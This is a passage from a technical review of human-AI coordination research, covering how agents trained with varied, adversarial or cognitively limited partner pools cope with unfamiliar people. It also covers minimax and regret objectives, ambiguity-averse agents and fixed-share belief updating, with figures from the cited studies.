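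A meta-trained network learns how to respond to the histories that occur in training, and has no separate formula for the posterior. An unfamiliar person may produce histories that hardly ever occur in training. Suppose the corridor robot trains for 10,000 episodes of 50 meetings, with 90 per cent yielders and 10 per cent pushers. Probably no episode would contain between 24 and 28 pushes. An exact Bayesian agent switches from favouring one type to favouring the other within that range, but the network gets almost no training on how to respond there.

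The network might switch just as sharply between "yielder" and "pusher", or it might choose a response between the two, which would better suit the person who pushes at 55 per cent of meetings. As in the regression experiments described earlier, the outcome may depend on how many different partners it trained with.

Theory offers limited help. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves that a trained network can approximate the correct probabilities over a set of candidate models, but the guarantee is an average over the training tasks, so a network could satisfy it and still do badly with a type of person that appears in one task in a thousand. The paper also proves a bound on the prediction error when every candidate is wrong, but only for a network constructed in the proof, not for a trained one.

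*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a trained transformer with the best possible Bayesian predictor. The gap between them includes a penalty that grows as inputs move further from those in training. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) raises a related problem for a network that predicts what will happen next while a separate policy chooses actions. The network learns from histories produced by particular policies, so a later change in policy may produce histories it cannot handle. An agent that reacts oddly to an unfamiliar person could cause the same problem, since its odd actions become part of the history.

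The test for rejecting a type is also harder to apply to agents like those of Mon-Williams and colleagues, which model partners only implicitly and have no list of types for a designer to check. But Albrecht and colleagues point out that any combination of types and beliefs is equivalent to a single type. So if designers also trained such an agent to predict its partner's next action, they could test those predictions as they would test a single type.

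### Care robots and unfamiliar preferences

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) tested trained robots with partners whose preferences differed from those in training. The simulated care tasks were scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, giving a bed bath and lifting a weak arm. One program controls a robot arm, and another controls a simplified human body that can move its arm or head to help. The simulated people can have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement.

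Each also prefers the robot to keep within a certain range of speed and contact force, and dislikes repeated new contacts after the first touch. The researchers weighted these preferences differently for different partners. Fully satisfying the preferences accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum reward at each step.

For each task, the researchers trained a population of 630 simulated people together with robots, then discarded the robots. They trained a new robot with only the five partners who most preferred speed, and tested it with the other 625. The robot scored lower with the unfamiliar partners, and almost the entire gap came from the part of the reward that measured their preferences. It could still carry out the tasks, but not in the way these partners preferred.

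The robot's inputs included its partner's preferred ranges and their weights, so it did not have to infer what the partner wanted. It also had no memory, so it could not build up a posterior during an episode. The result is therefore evidence that a narrow partner pool can leave a robot unable to act on a preference even when it is given that preference in numbers. It does not test how a robot updates its beliefs about a person.

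The gap shrank when the researchers trained the robot with more partners, or with partners drawn evenly from the whole population. All 630 partners were simulated, and their preferences varied only in speed, force and contact, so a person who wants the robot to stop whenever they speak would not fit anywhere in that population.

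## Making training partners cover more kinds of people

The simulated care robot coped better with unfamiliar preferences when its training partners came from the whole population. Designers of agents for real people can't draw partners from such a population, so they generate them and hope they resemble the people the agent will meet. Fictitious co-play relies on random starting weights for variety, while hidden-utility self-play relies on a list of preferences that the designers think up. Researchers have since looked for variety in conventions that clash, learned models of how partners play, the kitchen itself, and human limits and habits.

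### Coverage and diversity

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give a formula for how well a pool of partners covers the people an agent will meet:

S(D) = average over people π of [the largest J(π*, π) for any partner π* in D]

Here D is the pool, and J(π*, π) is the score when partner π* plays with person π. To calculate S, a designer would find each person's highest score with any member of the pool, then average those scores over everyone. A way of playing that many people share therefore affects S more than a rare one.

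Designers seldom have enough people to calculate S during training. They can more easily measure the pool's diversity, which is how much its members differ from one another. One common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy (unpredictability) of the pool's average behaviour minus the average entropy of its members' behaviour. It is zero if all members act alike.

A very diverse pool of training partners may not resemble any real person. Suppose everyone in a building pushes ahead in 40 to 60 per cent of corridor meetings. A pool in which half the walkers always push and half never do has a divergence of 1 bit, the most possible with two actions. If half the walkers instead push 40 per cent of the time and the rest 60 per cent, the divergence is only 0.03 bits, but the pool resembles the people far better. A robot trained with the first pool concludes after one push that the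 person always pushes, and it has had no training with anyone who pushes at one meeting and hangs back at another.

### Conventions that clash

Two cooks can behave differently in ways that don't matter. If they divide the work identically but walk different routes, either can replace the other and the team will make just as much soup. Sarkar and colleagues therefore compare conventions by their cross-play score, which is the score when a player using one convention works with a player using the other. A low score means the conventions work poorly together.

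CoMeDi builds a pool of conventions one at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. CoMeDi then trains each new convention to score well when paired with itself and badly when paired with the earlier convention it works best with.

On its own, this objective rewards sabotage. A cook can begin by leaving a plate in an odd place, where a copy of the cook would pick it up but a stranger would ignore it. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. If no one picks up the plate, the cook stops working, which lowers the cross-play score even though the two strategies may be nearly identical.

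They counter it with mixed-play. The game opens with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to pure self-play, and only the score after the switch counts. A cook that finds its plate untouched can no longer be sure that sabotage will pay. In full, the new convention πₙ maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α × J(πₙ, π*) + β × M(πₙ, π*)

where π* is the most compatible earlier convention, M is the mixed-play score, and α and β are weights.

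The choice of β mattered in a small test game where two players on a line of five positions score by landing on the same position and lose heavily by stepping off the line. With β at zero, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of cross-play games. With β at 0.5, no player did, and the new convention scored perfectly with itself. With β at 1, the new convention coordinated perfectly with the first in 24 per cent of games, so it had partly reproduced the convention it was supposed to differ from.

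Sarkar and colleagues then trained a single agent on a pool of eight conventions and had 25 people play with it in the ring-shaped kitchen. The agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent whose pool lacked mixed-play and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25.

The researchers also checked which conventions people followed. Of 5,000 situations from the games with people, 2,349 clearly matched one of the eight conventions. Half of these matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and a quarter matched the third. Three of the conventions matched almost none of the situations. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than any other, although nobody followed it perfectly.

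The unused conventions are a predictable result of the method. Adding a convention πₙ to the pool raises the coverage score S by at least

p(πₙ) × [J(πₙ, πₙ) − the largest J(πₙ, π*) for any earlier π*]

where p(πₙ) is the probability of meeting that convention in use. CoMeDi's training objective leaves out p(πₙ), because the designers don't know it. A convention that nobody follows is therefore worth as much in training as one that half the population follows.

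### Sampling partners from a learned model

A pool of eight training partners, or even a hundred, leaves gaps between its members. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method meant to fill these gaps with a model that can produce any number of partners. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on recorded games. The encoder compresses a game into a short list of numbers, z, that describes how a player behaved, and the decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training also pushes the values of z towards a standard bell curve, so drawing a fresh z from that curve and giving it to the decoder produces a new partner. The agent then learns by trial and error, with a newly drawn partner in every episode.

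The recorded games can come from programs, people or both. Liang and colleagues had only 20 to 50 human games, so they trained the model on simulated partners first and then adjusted it with the human games. They encoded those games, averaged the values of z, and centred the bell curve on that average. This moves the sampled values towards those of people but leaves the spread unchanged. If people fall into two groups, the new centre lies between them and may not match anyone.

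Eighty people tested the agents in Counter Circuit and in a new version of it where cooks could make onion or tomato soup. When it used human games, GAMMA scored 60 per cent higher than the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43 per cent higher in the two-soup version. Without human games, GAMMA scored 88 in the two-soup version, while an agent trained directly with the same simulated pool scored 64.

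This study also adds to the dispute over human data. In the two-soup kitchen, training an agent with a clone of recorded people worked best of the earlier methods, ahead of fictitious co-play and two other methods based on simulated pools. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite in kitchens with only one recipe.

CoMeDi's pool for the two-soup kitchen contained no partner that used tomatoes. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the spoiled soup that an onion cook and a tomato cook make together. Mixed-play probably contributes, since it requires a convention to score well after a mixed opening, which is hard if the opening has spoiled a pot. When Liang and colleagues trained GAMMA on games from this pool, it produced no tomato cooks either. A generative model that blends and recombines the behaviour in its data can't supply a preference that is missing from all of it.

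### What has overtaken CoMeDi and GAMMA

Both methods have since lost their lead. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, argue that lowering cross-play scores encourages uncooperative partners even with mixed-play. They keep GAMMA's generative model, freeze its weights, and train an adversary to choose the values of z. The adversary looks for partners with high regret:

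Regret = J(partner, partner) − J(partner, agent)

A partner has high regret if it plays well with its own copy but badly with the agent. The adversary gains nothing by choosing a partner that cannot score with anybody, because that partner has no regret. When the researchers instead had the adversary minimise the team's score, it kept choosing useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

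In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38 per cent above the previous best in the two-soup kitchen. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's. The study used a version of GAMMA trained only on simulated partners, so it does not show whether training with the adversary helps more than adding data from a few dozen human games.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies training partners without a generative model. The partners lose points for coming close to certain situations, such as standing on a particular square, so they must find another way to do the job. Blocking an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the training program estimates how much each block hurts performance and gradually chooses the more harmful ones less often. In Counter Circuit, this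 raised the average cross-play score from 119 to 168.

Forty people played with the agents in the five original kitchens. Kang and colleagues' agent scored highest in all five, ahead of GAMMA, fictitious co-play and three other recent methods, each of which did well only in particular kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered. But its training partners differ mainly in their routes, and all of them still try to deliver soup.

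Training with a wider range of partners can also hurt an agent's performance. In Forced Coordination, a kitchen where each cook must keep to a precise role, an agent trained on an ordinary pool of partners outscored both GAMMA and a newer method that models partners' hidden strategies when each was paired with unfamiliar programs. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) suggests that preparing for poor or uncooperative teammates may have made the other two less effective in this kind of kitchen.

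### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

An agent that trains in only one environment can rely on habits that only work there. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, show this with a simple game. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score by entering different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when one of them plays with a partner from a pair that learned a different rule. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, a fixed rule like this no longer works.

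Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play in randomly arranged versions of the game, leaving out the original arrangement. They then paired separately trained agents in the original arrangement. The agents earned a normalised reward of 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a perfect response to the partner. Agents trained with fictitious co-play coped with new partners in the arrangement they had practised, but failed when the squares were rearranged.

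The researchers applied the same idea to Overcooked, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The resulting agent, CEC, trained only with itself. People scored higher with CEC than with agents trained on partner pools, and rated it above all the others.

Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained agents by self-play across many generated kitchens, as CEC does. Six of these agents, each saved early, midway and late in training, became the partner pool. They then trained a new agent with memory, drawing both a partner and a kitchen for each episode. Its objective is

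J(π) = average over kitchens m and partners π′ of the score when π and π′ cook in m

The agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen. To do this well, it must anticipate its partner's move, so the training encourages it to keep information about the partner in memory.

Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game to separate the effects of varying partners and varying environments. The game has two goals, and the two players score only while both stand on the same one. They tested agents with familiar and unfamiliar partners, and with goals in familiar and unfamiliar places. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new places. CEC handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it earned about half as much as CECP. Varying the environment had been enough to remove arbitrary habits in Jha and colleagues'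 game, but it was not enough here.

CEC also lacks the prediction task, so comparing it with CECP does not completely isolate the effect of partner variety. In Overcooked, removing that task from CECP clearly lowered its cross-play scores. Zhang and colleagues also report that Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, using standard networks, without good results. Prediction may therefore be part of why the combination works.

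In the study with 73 people, CECP outscored CEC, fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, maximum entropy population (MEP, which rewards an unpredictable pool), and PACE (which rewards the agent for identifying its partner). All five of those methods except CEC had trained in the two test kitchens, the ring and Counter Circuit. Participants also rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less. The study did not include GAMMA or the newer methods that had beaten GAMMA, and no other human study has compared them with CECP.

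CECP tracks its partner's skill to some extent. A classifier trained on its memory could tell whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and became more accurate as the game went on. With human players, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how experienced they said they were. CECP also adjusted its play. With a skilled partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, relying on the partner to help fill it, but with a weak one, it carried the onion to a pot that needed only one more.

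People differ in more than skill. All of CECP's training partners pursue the ordinary score, so none of them represents a person who would rather make a different dish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is limited by the variety of partners and kitchens in training.

They also measured how diverse each method's partner pool was, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence for populations of eight agents.

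| Partner pool | Average of the five original kitchens | Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.456 | 0.493 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.366 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.384 | 0.377 |
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.334 |

CECP had the least diverse pool in both kitchens tested with people, yet people scored highest with its agent. This is evidence against ranking pools by how much their members differ, though the agent's training on varied kitchens and the prediction task may explain the scores. The averages can also hide near-duplicates, such as two members of the MEP pool whose divergence in one kitchen was only 0.005.

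### Partners with human limits

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, argue that shaping partners' rewards builds in the designer's biases. They instead give all partners the same reward and vary their reactions and eyesight, based on what is known about human bodies.

Their test is a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. Each simulated partner sees the craft with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. It must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds between actions. It also misses changes in speed or tilt that are smaller than a roughly fixed percentage of the current value, in line with Weber's law of human perception.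 For each of 45 partners, the researchers drew these limits at random within ranges taken mostly from studies of people. The partners first learned to land the craft alone, and then operated the side thrusters while the agent learned to use the main engine.

In a pilot study, 20 people who were new to the game each played ten rounds alone. Simmons and colleagues compared their play with that of the artificial players on 22 features, such as how long they held each key. The limited partners were at a statistical distance of 4.12 from the people, and ordinary agents were at 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, so the limits made the partners more like people but not indistinguishable from them.

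The partners also varied less than people in some respects. The time players held the main engine had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds among people and 49 among the limited partners. The limited partners also corrected tilts faster, in 131 milliseconds on average compared with 286 for people, and were slightly faster than ordinary agents. The pool may therefore still not represent novices or people with slow reactions, and it would not represent someone who wants something other than a safe, economical landing.

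The agent trained with limited partners did about as well as agents trained by fictitious co-play or with another common kind of population when tested with artificial partners that none of them had trained with. Every agent found the limited partners hardest to work with, and scores varied far more from one limited partner to another than they did among other kinds of partner. Simmons and colleagues have not yet tested their agent with people.

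### Partners that respond to the agent

All these partners have fixed weights, and few of them had any reason to learn to adjust to a teammate. People do adjust, and an agent that treats them as fixed may keep changing its behavior just as they adapt to it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by training agents in levels. Level-0 agents are fixed partners that do not model anyone. Level-1 agents train with these and learn to adapt to them. The final agent, at level 2, trains with a set of frozen level-1 agents, so it learns how an adaptive partner will respond to its actions.

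The test kitchen has three recipes, and each needs one ingredient from each player. The players cannot talk, so they must agree on a recipe through their actions. Level-1 agents learned to wait, choosing a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to choose first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of episodes. It had absorbed a prior that partners follow, which could cause trouble with a person who also likes to lead.

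Biswas and colleagues prove that this scheme prevents private signals like CoMeDi's handshakes from developing. If the hand-designed level-0 partners use no private signals and stay frozen, an agent that plays optimally with all of them has no one to share such a signal with, and the same holds at each level above. The proof assumes that a single policy can be optimal with every partner in the set, even though the agent isn't told which one it has. This assumption is demanding, and it fails for the corridor robot because, at the first meeting, going is best with a yielder and waiting is best with a pusher.

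The practical results don't depend on the proof. The researchers trained six network designs with fixed partners and again with adaptive ones, then tested them with new level-1 partners. Nested training raised the success rate for every design, by between 19 and 57 percentage points. However, the test favours nested training because the test partners came from the same process as the training partners.

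In a study that provides more independent evidence, 25 people completed 79.6 per cent of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five episodes of a round, the success rate rose with the nested agent and stayed flat with PACE. Participants also found the nested agent more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. The scheme still assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner in a limited number of steps. Someone who adapts by habit or out of irritation may behave differently, and Biswas and colleagues leave it to future work to model partners on how real people adapt.

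### Do scores with artificial partners predict scores with people?

Most studies compare methods with artificial partners before recruiting people, and many stop there. Results with artificial partners sometimes match results with people. CECP ranked first with separately trained copies, with clones of recorded people and with live participants, as did Kang and colleagues' agent. In both cases, the people and the artificial partners had the same aim, delivering soup in a standard kitchen, and agreement seems most likely under those conditions.

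One agent's lead over another in tests with a human clone may not be the same size with people. Chaudhary and colleagues' agent clearly beat GAMMA with a human clone in both of their test kitchens, but with people it won in only one. They suspect that both agents were close to the best possible score in the other. The ranking of agents can also differ between tests. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests in Counter Circuit, fictitious co-play averaged 107 and GAMMA 74, but Liang and colleagues found that people scored higher with GAMMA there. The two teams trained their agents separately, so differences in training may explain part of this. Tests with clones also favour agents trained with clones, so Liang and colleagues did not use them to judge agents trained on human data.

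Cross-play between copies of an agent cannot reveal an assumption that all the copies share. For example, the fictitious co-play agents that knew only onion soup could score perfectly with one another and still ruin a tomato cook's work. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) call high cross-play scores between training runs "necessary, but not sufficient" for working with unfamiliar partners. They add that a test population can be varied and new to the agent without resembling anyone the agent will meet.

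Chirra and colleagues achieved high cross-play scores without any partner pool. They asked language models to write game-playing programs and improve them by testing each program with copies of itself. In the hardest OvercookedV2 kitchens, the players must agree on a convention during the game. In one of these, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 in separate runs averaged 218 points together, while separately trained fictitious co-play agents averaged 23. No live players took part, but for Hanabi the researchers used a closer substitute, bots trained on records of human games. The best scores with these bots came from self-play guided by a program that a language model had written from human players' conventions.

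The choice of game also limits the evidence. Gessler and colleagues traced most failures in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations, and they consider the game unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. A method may therefore do well by exposing the agent to more situations in the game, without covering more kinds of people. Outside Overcooked, it is largely unknown how cross-play scores relate to scores with people. Simmons and colleagues plan to measure this directly in Lunar Lander, where 100 people will play with four types of agent that they have already ranked by cross-play.

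## Acting well when the partner may be unlike any seen in training

Any pool of training partners, however varied, will underrepresent some kinds of people the agent meets in use and omit others. Designers who cannot improve the pool can still change how much weight each partner gets in training, what the agent does when it is uncertain, and how quickly it revises its estimate of a partner.

### Training for the least favourable mix

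Drawing every partner in the pool equally often is itself a choice of prior, and the people an agent meets may be distributed quite differently. Villin and colleagues, in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, avoid guessing at the true distribution. Their training program keeps shifting the partner distribution to make it as unfavourable as possible for the agent, while the agent learns to do well under it. The objective, known as maximin, is

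max over policies π of [ min over distributions p of Σ p(θ) × J(π, θ) ]

where J(π, θ) is the expected score with a partner of type θ, and the sum covers the whole pool.

The inner minimum is the agent's score with its worst partner, because an average cannot be lower than its smallest value and the distribution may put all its weight on that partner. A policy that solves the problem therefore has the highest worst-case score possible with this pool, and its average score under any mix of these partners is at least that high.

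The training program starts with equal weights on all partners. At each step it measures the agent's score with every partner, shifts some weight to those with whom the agent does badly, and adjusts the agent to score better under the new weights. A partner with whom no agent can score could end up with all the weight, so Villin and colleagues also try a version based on regret, which ignores such partners. They measure regret as how far the agent falls short of the best score any agent could achieve with each partner, so they need a best response to every partner, which takes a lot of computation to find.

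### A robot with one choice

The two versions can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a kitchen robot must choose one action before seeing the cook do anything. In its partner distribution, 90 per cent of cooks use the top pot and 10 per cent use the bottom one. The highest possible score is 10 with a top-pot cook and 8 with a bottom-pot cook.

| What the robot does | Score with top-pot cook | Score with bottom-pot cook | Average under the 90/10 prior | Worst score | Worst regret |
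|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps at the top pot | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Fetches dishes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Helps at the bottom pot | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Helps at the top pot 20% of the time, otherwise fetches dishes | 6.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Ordinary training would produce a robot that helps at the top pot. Training to maximize the worst-case score would produce one that always fetches dishes. Training to minimize the worst-case regret would produce the mixture in the last row, whose regret is 3.2 with either cook. Helping at the top pot more often would raise the robot's regret with bottom-pot cooks, and helping there less often would raise its regret with top-pot cooks.

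Top-pot cooks, who are the majority, lose 4 points out of 10 if the robot protects the worst score, and 3.2 if it protects against regret. In a building where the 90/10 prior is correct, the average score drops from 9 to 6 in the first case and to 6.6 in the second. The robot in this example chooses only once, so it can't make up the loss. Over a longer shift, it could see which pot the cook used and then help there, and most of the loss would come in the first few minutes.

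Designers who know something about the people can also assume a limit on how far the distribution will shift. Villin and colleagues mention this option but do not test it. If it is certain that at least 80 per cent of cooks use the top pot, helping there earns an average of at least 8, so the robot has no reason to do otherwise.

Regret is rarely zero, even for an ideal agent. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents who each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no agent can be sure of succeeding with both.

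*ROTATE* extends the regret objective beyond a fixed pool by repeatedly training new partners with whom the agent has high regret. The new partners must be competent, meaning that they can reach a set score with a suitable teammate. This condition still allows sabotage of the kind seen with CoMeDi's handshakes, because a partner can become useless as soon as play departs from what its ideal teammate would do. *ROTATE* therefore rewards competence in every situation that arises in training. This excludes saboteurs, but it may also exclude partners like a real novice who manages well until the robot does something unexpected and then freezes.

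### How far the guarantee reaches

The maximin guarantee covers only partners in the pool, since changing the weights cannot add a missing type. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to people who closely resemble a training partner. They define the distance between two partners as the sum of the differences between their action probabilities, in whichever situation makes that sum largest. If everyone the agent meets is within a distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst score is lower than its worst score in training by less than

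ε × T² × r / 2

where T is the number of steps in a game and r is the largest reward possible in one step. The corresponding limit for regret is twice as large.

This formula is almost useless for a game as long as Overcooked. Suppose two cooks behave identically except at one junction, where one turns left 50 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent, and both otherwise turn right. The distance between them is 0.02. With 400 steps and a reward of 20 per soup, the formula allows a loss of about 32,000 points, in a game where good pairs score a few hundred. The tomato cook is much further from the onion cooks, because he does something they never do. The formula also doesn't protect the average score, because everyone the agent meets might resemble its worst training partner.

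### Tests with programs

Villin and colleagues first used a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. The agents trained with copies of themselves and with nine simple opponents, such as one that always defects and one that repeats the agent's last move.

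The agent trained to maximize its worst-case score learned mostly to defect. It scored worst against an opponent that always defected, so training gave that opponent nearly all the weight, and the agent rarely met a cooperative one. Two copies of it playing each other earned 3 points each over three rounds, when they could have earned 12. The agent trained to minimize its worst-case regret had a largest regret of 3.79 points, compared with 9.00 for the first agent and 4.97 for an agent trained with equal weights on the opponents. Its average score with the training opponents was 8.23, slightly below the equal-weights agent's 8.54.

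These scores count only the agent's own points, so they leave out the loss to a person who cooperated with the habitual defector, who would get nothing in most rounds. When the two sides' interests differ, an agent that prepares for the worst partner can end up treating every partner that way.

The second test used a cooking game from Melting Pot, a public collection of games for testing groups of agents. Both cooks share the reward, and each sees only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues generated ten training partners with different attitudes to risk and to their teammate's reward. For testing, they generated ten more in the same way and also used Melting Pot's own test partners. Each cell gives the average score followed by the worst score.

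| Weights used in training | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable for the score | 266.9 / 225.3 | 195.7 / 66.0 | 273.8 / 224.9 |
| Least favourable for regret | 232.0 / 144.3 | 172.2 / 65.1 | 206.8 / 148.7 |
| Equal | 209.7 / 96.8 | 151.4 / 33.6 | 171.8 / 106.3 |
| Copies of the agent only | 124.8 / 15.7 | 117.4 / 6.7 | 101.2 / 29.0 |

Training to raise the worst score gave the best result in every column, with no sign that it hurt performance with ordinary partners. The equal-weights agent was trained to maximise exactly the average in the first column, so no other agent could have beaten it there if its training had succeeded, yet it finished 57 points behind. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the weights works like a well-ordered course of lessons, which helps the agent learn faster. Some of the advantage with new partners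 may therefore come from better training in general rather than from protection against bad cases. The worst score also fell from 225.3 to 66.0, so little of the guarantee carries over, even to partners from the same generator.

No people took part in these tests. The closest evidence comes from Chaudhary and colleagues, whose regret-seeking adversary produced mixed results with people. To avoid training a best response to every partner, they assume that the score a partner gets with a copy of itself is the best possible score with that partner. This fails for partners that do only one part of the task. Two cooks who only fetch dishes make no soup together, so the method calculates zero regret for such a cook, however badly the agent works with them.

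### Risk and ambiguity

Minimax training makes an agent cautious with everyone. An agent could instead be cautious only with people it does not understand, but it would need to notice when it does not understand someone.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown too. Suppose one box holds ten white marbles worth nothing. A second holds five green marbles worth 1 point each and five red ones worth −1 point each. A third holds ten blue marbles, and nobody has said what they are worth. Drawing from the first box has a certain outcome, drawing from the second is risky, and drawing from the third is ambiguous.

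A Bayes-optimal agent treats the second and third boxes alike. It needs a prior over the value of a blue marble, and if that prior makes −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, both boxes have an expected value of zero. The expected value doesn't show whether the prior summarises thousands of similar cases or is little more than a guess. Likewise, the corridor robot assigns a probability of 0.26 to the next walker pushing, and acts on that figure whether the walker resembles those it trained with or is a child on a scooter.

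People don't always act as if they held a single prior. In a well-known thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg asked people to choose between a box with a known mix of two colours and one with an unknown mix. They tend to prefer the known box whichever colour wins. No single prior explains this, because anyone who thinks the unknown box is short of one colour should choose it when the other colour wins. The preference can be explained if the person holds several priors and values each action by its expected reward under the prior that is most pessimistic about that action. This is similar to the maximin rule, but the agent applies it when choosing. As evidence accumulates, the priors converge and the agent becomes less cautious.

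### Learning from disagreement

Grau-Moya and colleagues build this kind of caution into meta-training in two stages. They first train 20 agents separately, each from different random starting weights, on boxes of red, green and white marbles. The agents give similar values to each choice on familiar boxes, because they have all learned the same correct answer, but their values differ on unfamiliar boxes, where training did not force them to agree.

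The researchers then freeze these agents and train another network on top of them. For each action, this network receives only the mean and spread of the 20 values, so it can detect that a box is unfamiliar but learns little else about it. Its training includes blue marbles, which the 20 agents never encountered. It learns to treat disagreement among the agents as a bad sign if blue marbles lose a point, and as a good sign if they earn one.

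The test used yellow marbles, which no network had seen before. Agents that had lost points from blue marbles avoided boxes with many yellow marbles, while agents that had earned many points from blue marbles sought those boxes out. The same thing happened in a small grid world where the agent moved around collecting marbles. There, the cautious agent also collected slightly fewer of the green marbles it had learned were good, because it was steering around the unfamiliar ones.

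How the agent responds to unfamiliar situations therefore also depends on its training. Designers who used the method for partners would have to choose some unfamiliar partners for the second stage and decide how well working with them turns out, which amounts to choosing a prior about strangers. The method also relies on the first group of agents disagreeing when a situation is unfamiliar. If they all trained with cooks who make onion soup, they might all be equally confident that a pot with a tomato in it needs an onion.

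None of these experiments included a partner, and nobody appears to have tried the method with people. The closest evidence from people concerns a different kind of uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person tells an AI model which puzzle piece to place, and the model may be unsure which piece the person means. When researchers asked three models for their beliefs about the pieces, the models' uncertainty rose as the instructions became vaguer, but not when similar pieces were available, although these caused more errors. The models asked for clarification in only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of turns. In a separate experiment with 210 people, those who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78 per cent of its wrong placements. An agent that detects its own uncertainty therefore still has to communicate it to the person in a useful way.

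### Keeping the belief movable

An agent may also fail because it has become too sure of its partner's type. Suppose a cook visits a favourite pot nine times out of ten, and a robot starts with even odds on whether that is the top or the bottom pot. After seeing 20 trips to the top pot, a robot that applies Bayes' rule is almost certain that the cook favours it. If the cook's favourite then changes to the bottom pot, the robot must see 21 trips there before it thinks the bottom pot is the more likely favourite.

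TALENTS, the method that fell behind ordinary pool training in Forced Coordination, deals with this through an older technique called fixed-share updating. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the full account. TALENTS learns a generative model of partners from recorded games between programs and sorts their strategies into clusters, 11 in one kitchen. It then trains an agent with partners generated from each cluster, and tells the agent which cluster its partner came from. In use nobody can tell it, so it keeps a weight for each cluster. After each action by the partner, it updates the weights in two steps:

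1. Multiply each cluster's weight by (the probability that cluster gave to the action)^η, then scale the weights to add up to one.
2. Keep a share 1 − α of each weight, and divide the remaining α equally among all K clusters.

With η = 1 and α = 0, this update is Bayes' rule. TALENTS uses η = 0.2, which weakens the effect of each action, and α = 0.4. No weight can fall below α/K, so no cluster is ruled out. This minimum also prevents the breakdown that occurs in HBA when a partner switches between two fully predictable types.

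With these settings and only two types, the robot's weight for "top pot" would level off at 64 per cent, no matter how many times the cook went there. One trip to the bottom pot would then raise the weight for "bottom pot" from 36 to 48 per cent, and a second would raise it to 55. The robot would therefore ignore a single slip but follow the cook after two trips in a row, so two consecutive slips would mislead it.

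The researchers tested this by replacing an artificial partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step kept playing as if it still had the first partner and scored lower in the second half.

In a user study, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, using a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. People scored higher with TALENTS than with GAMMA or with an agent trained on the pool in the ordinary way (p < 0.05 for each). They also rated teamwork with TALENTS as more fluent than with the ordinary agent, and trusted it more. But the study did not include the version without sharing, so it cannot show how much of the lead came from having a belief that can shift. Some of the lead could also come from TALENTS having learned a separate response to each cluster,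 which the other agents had not.

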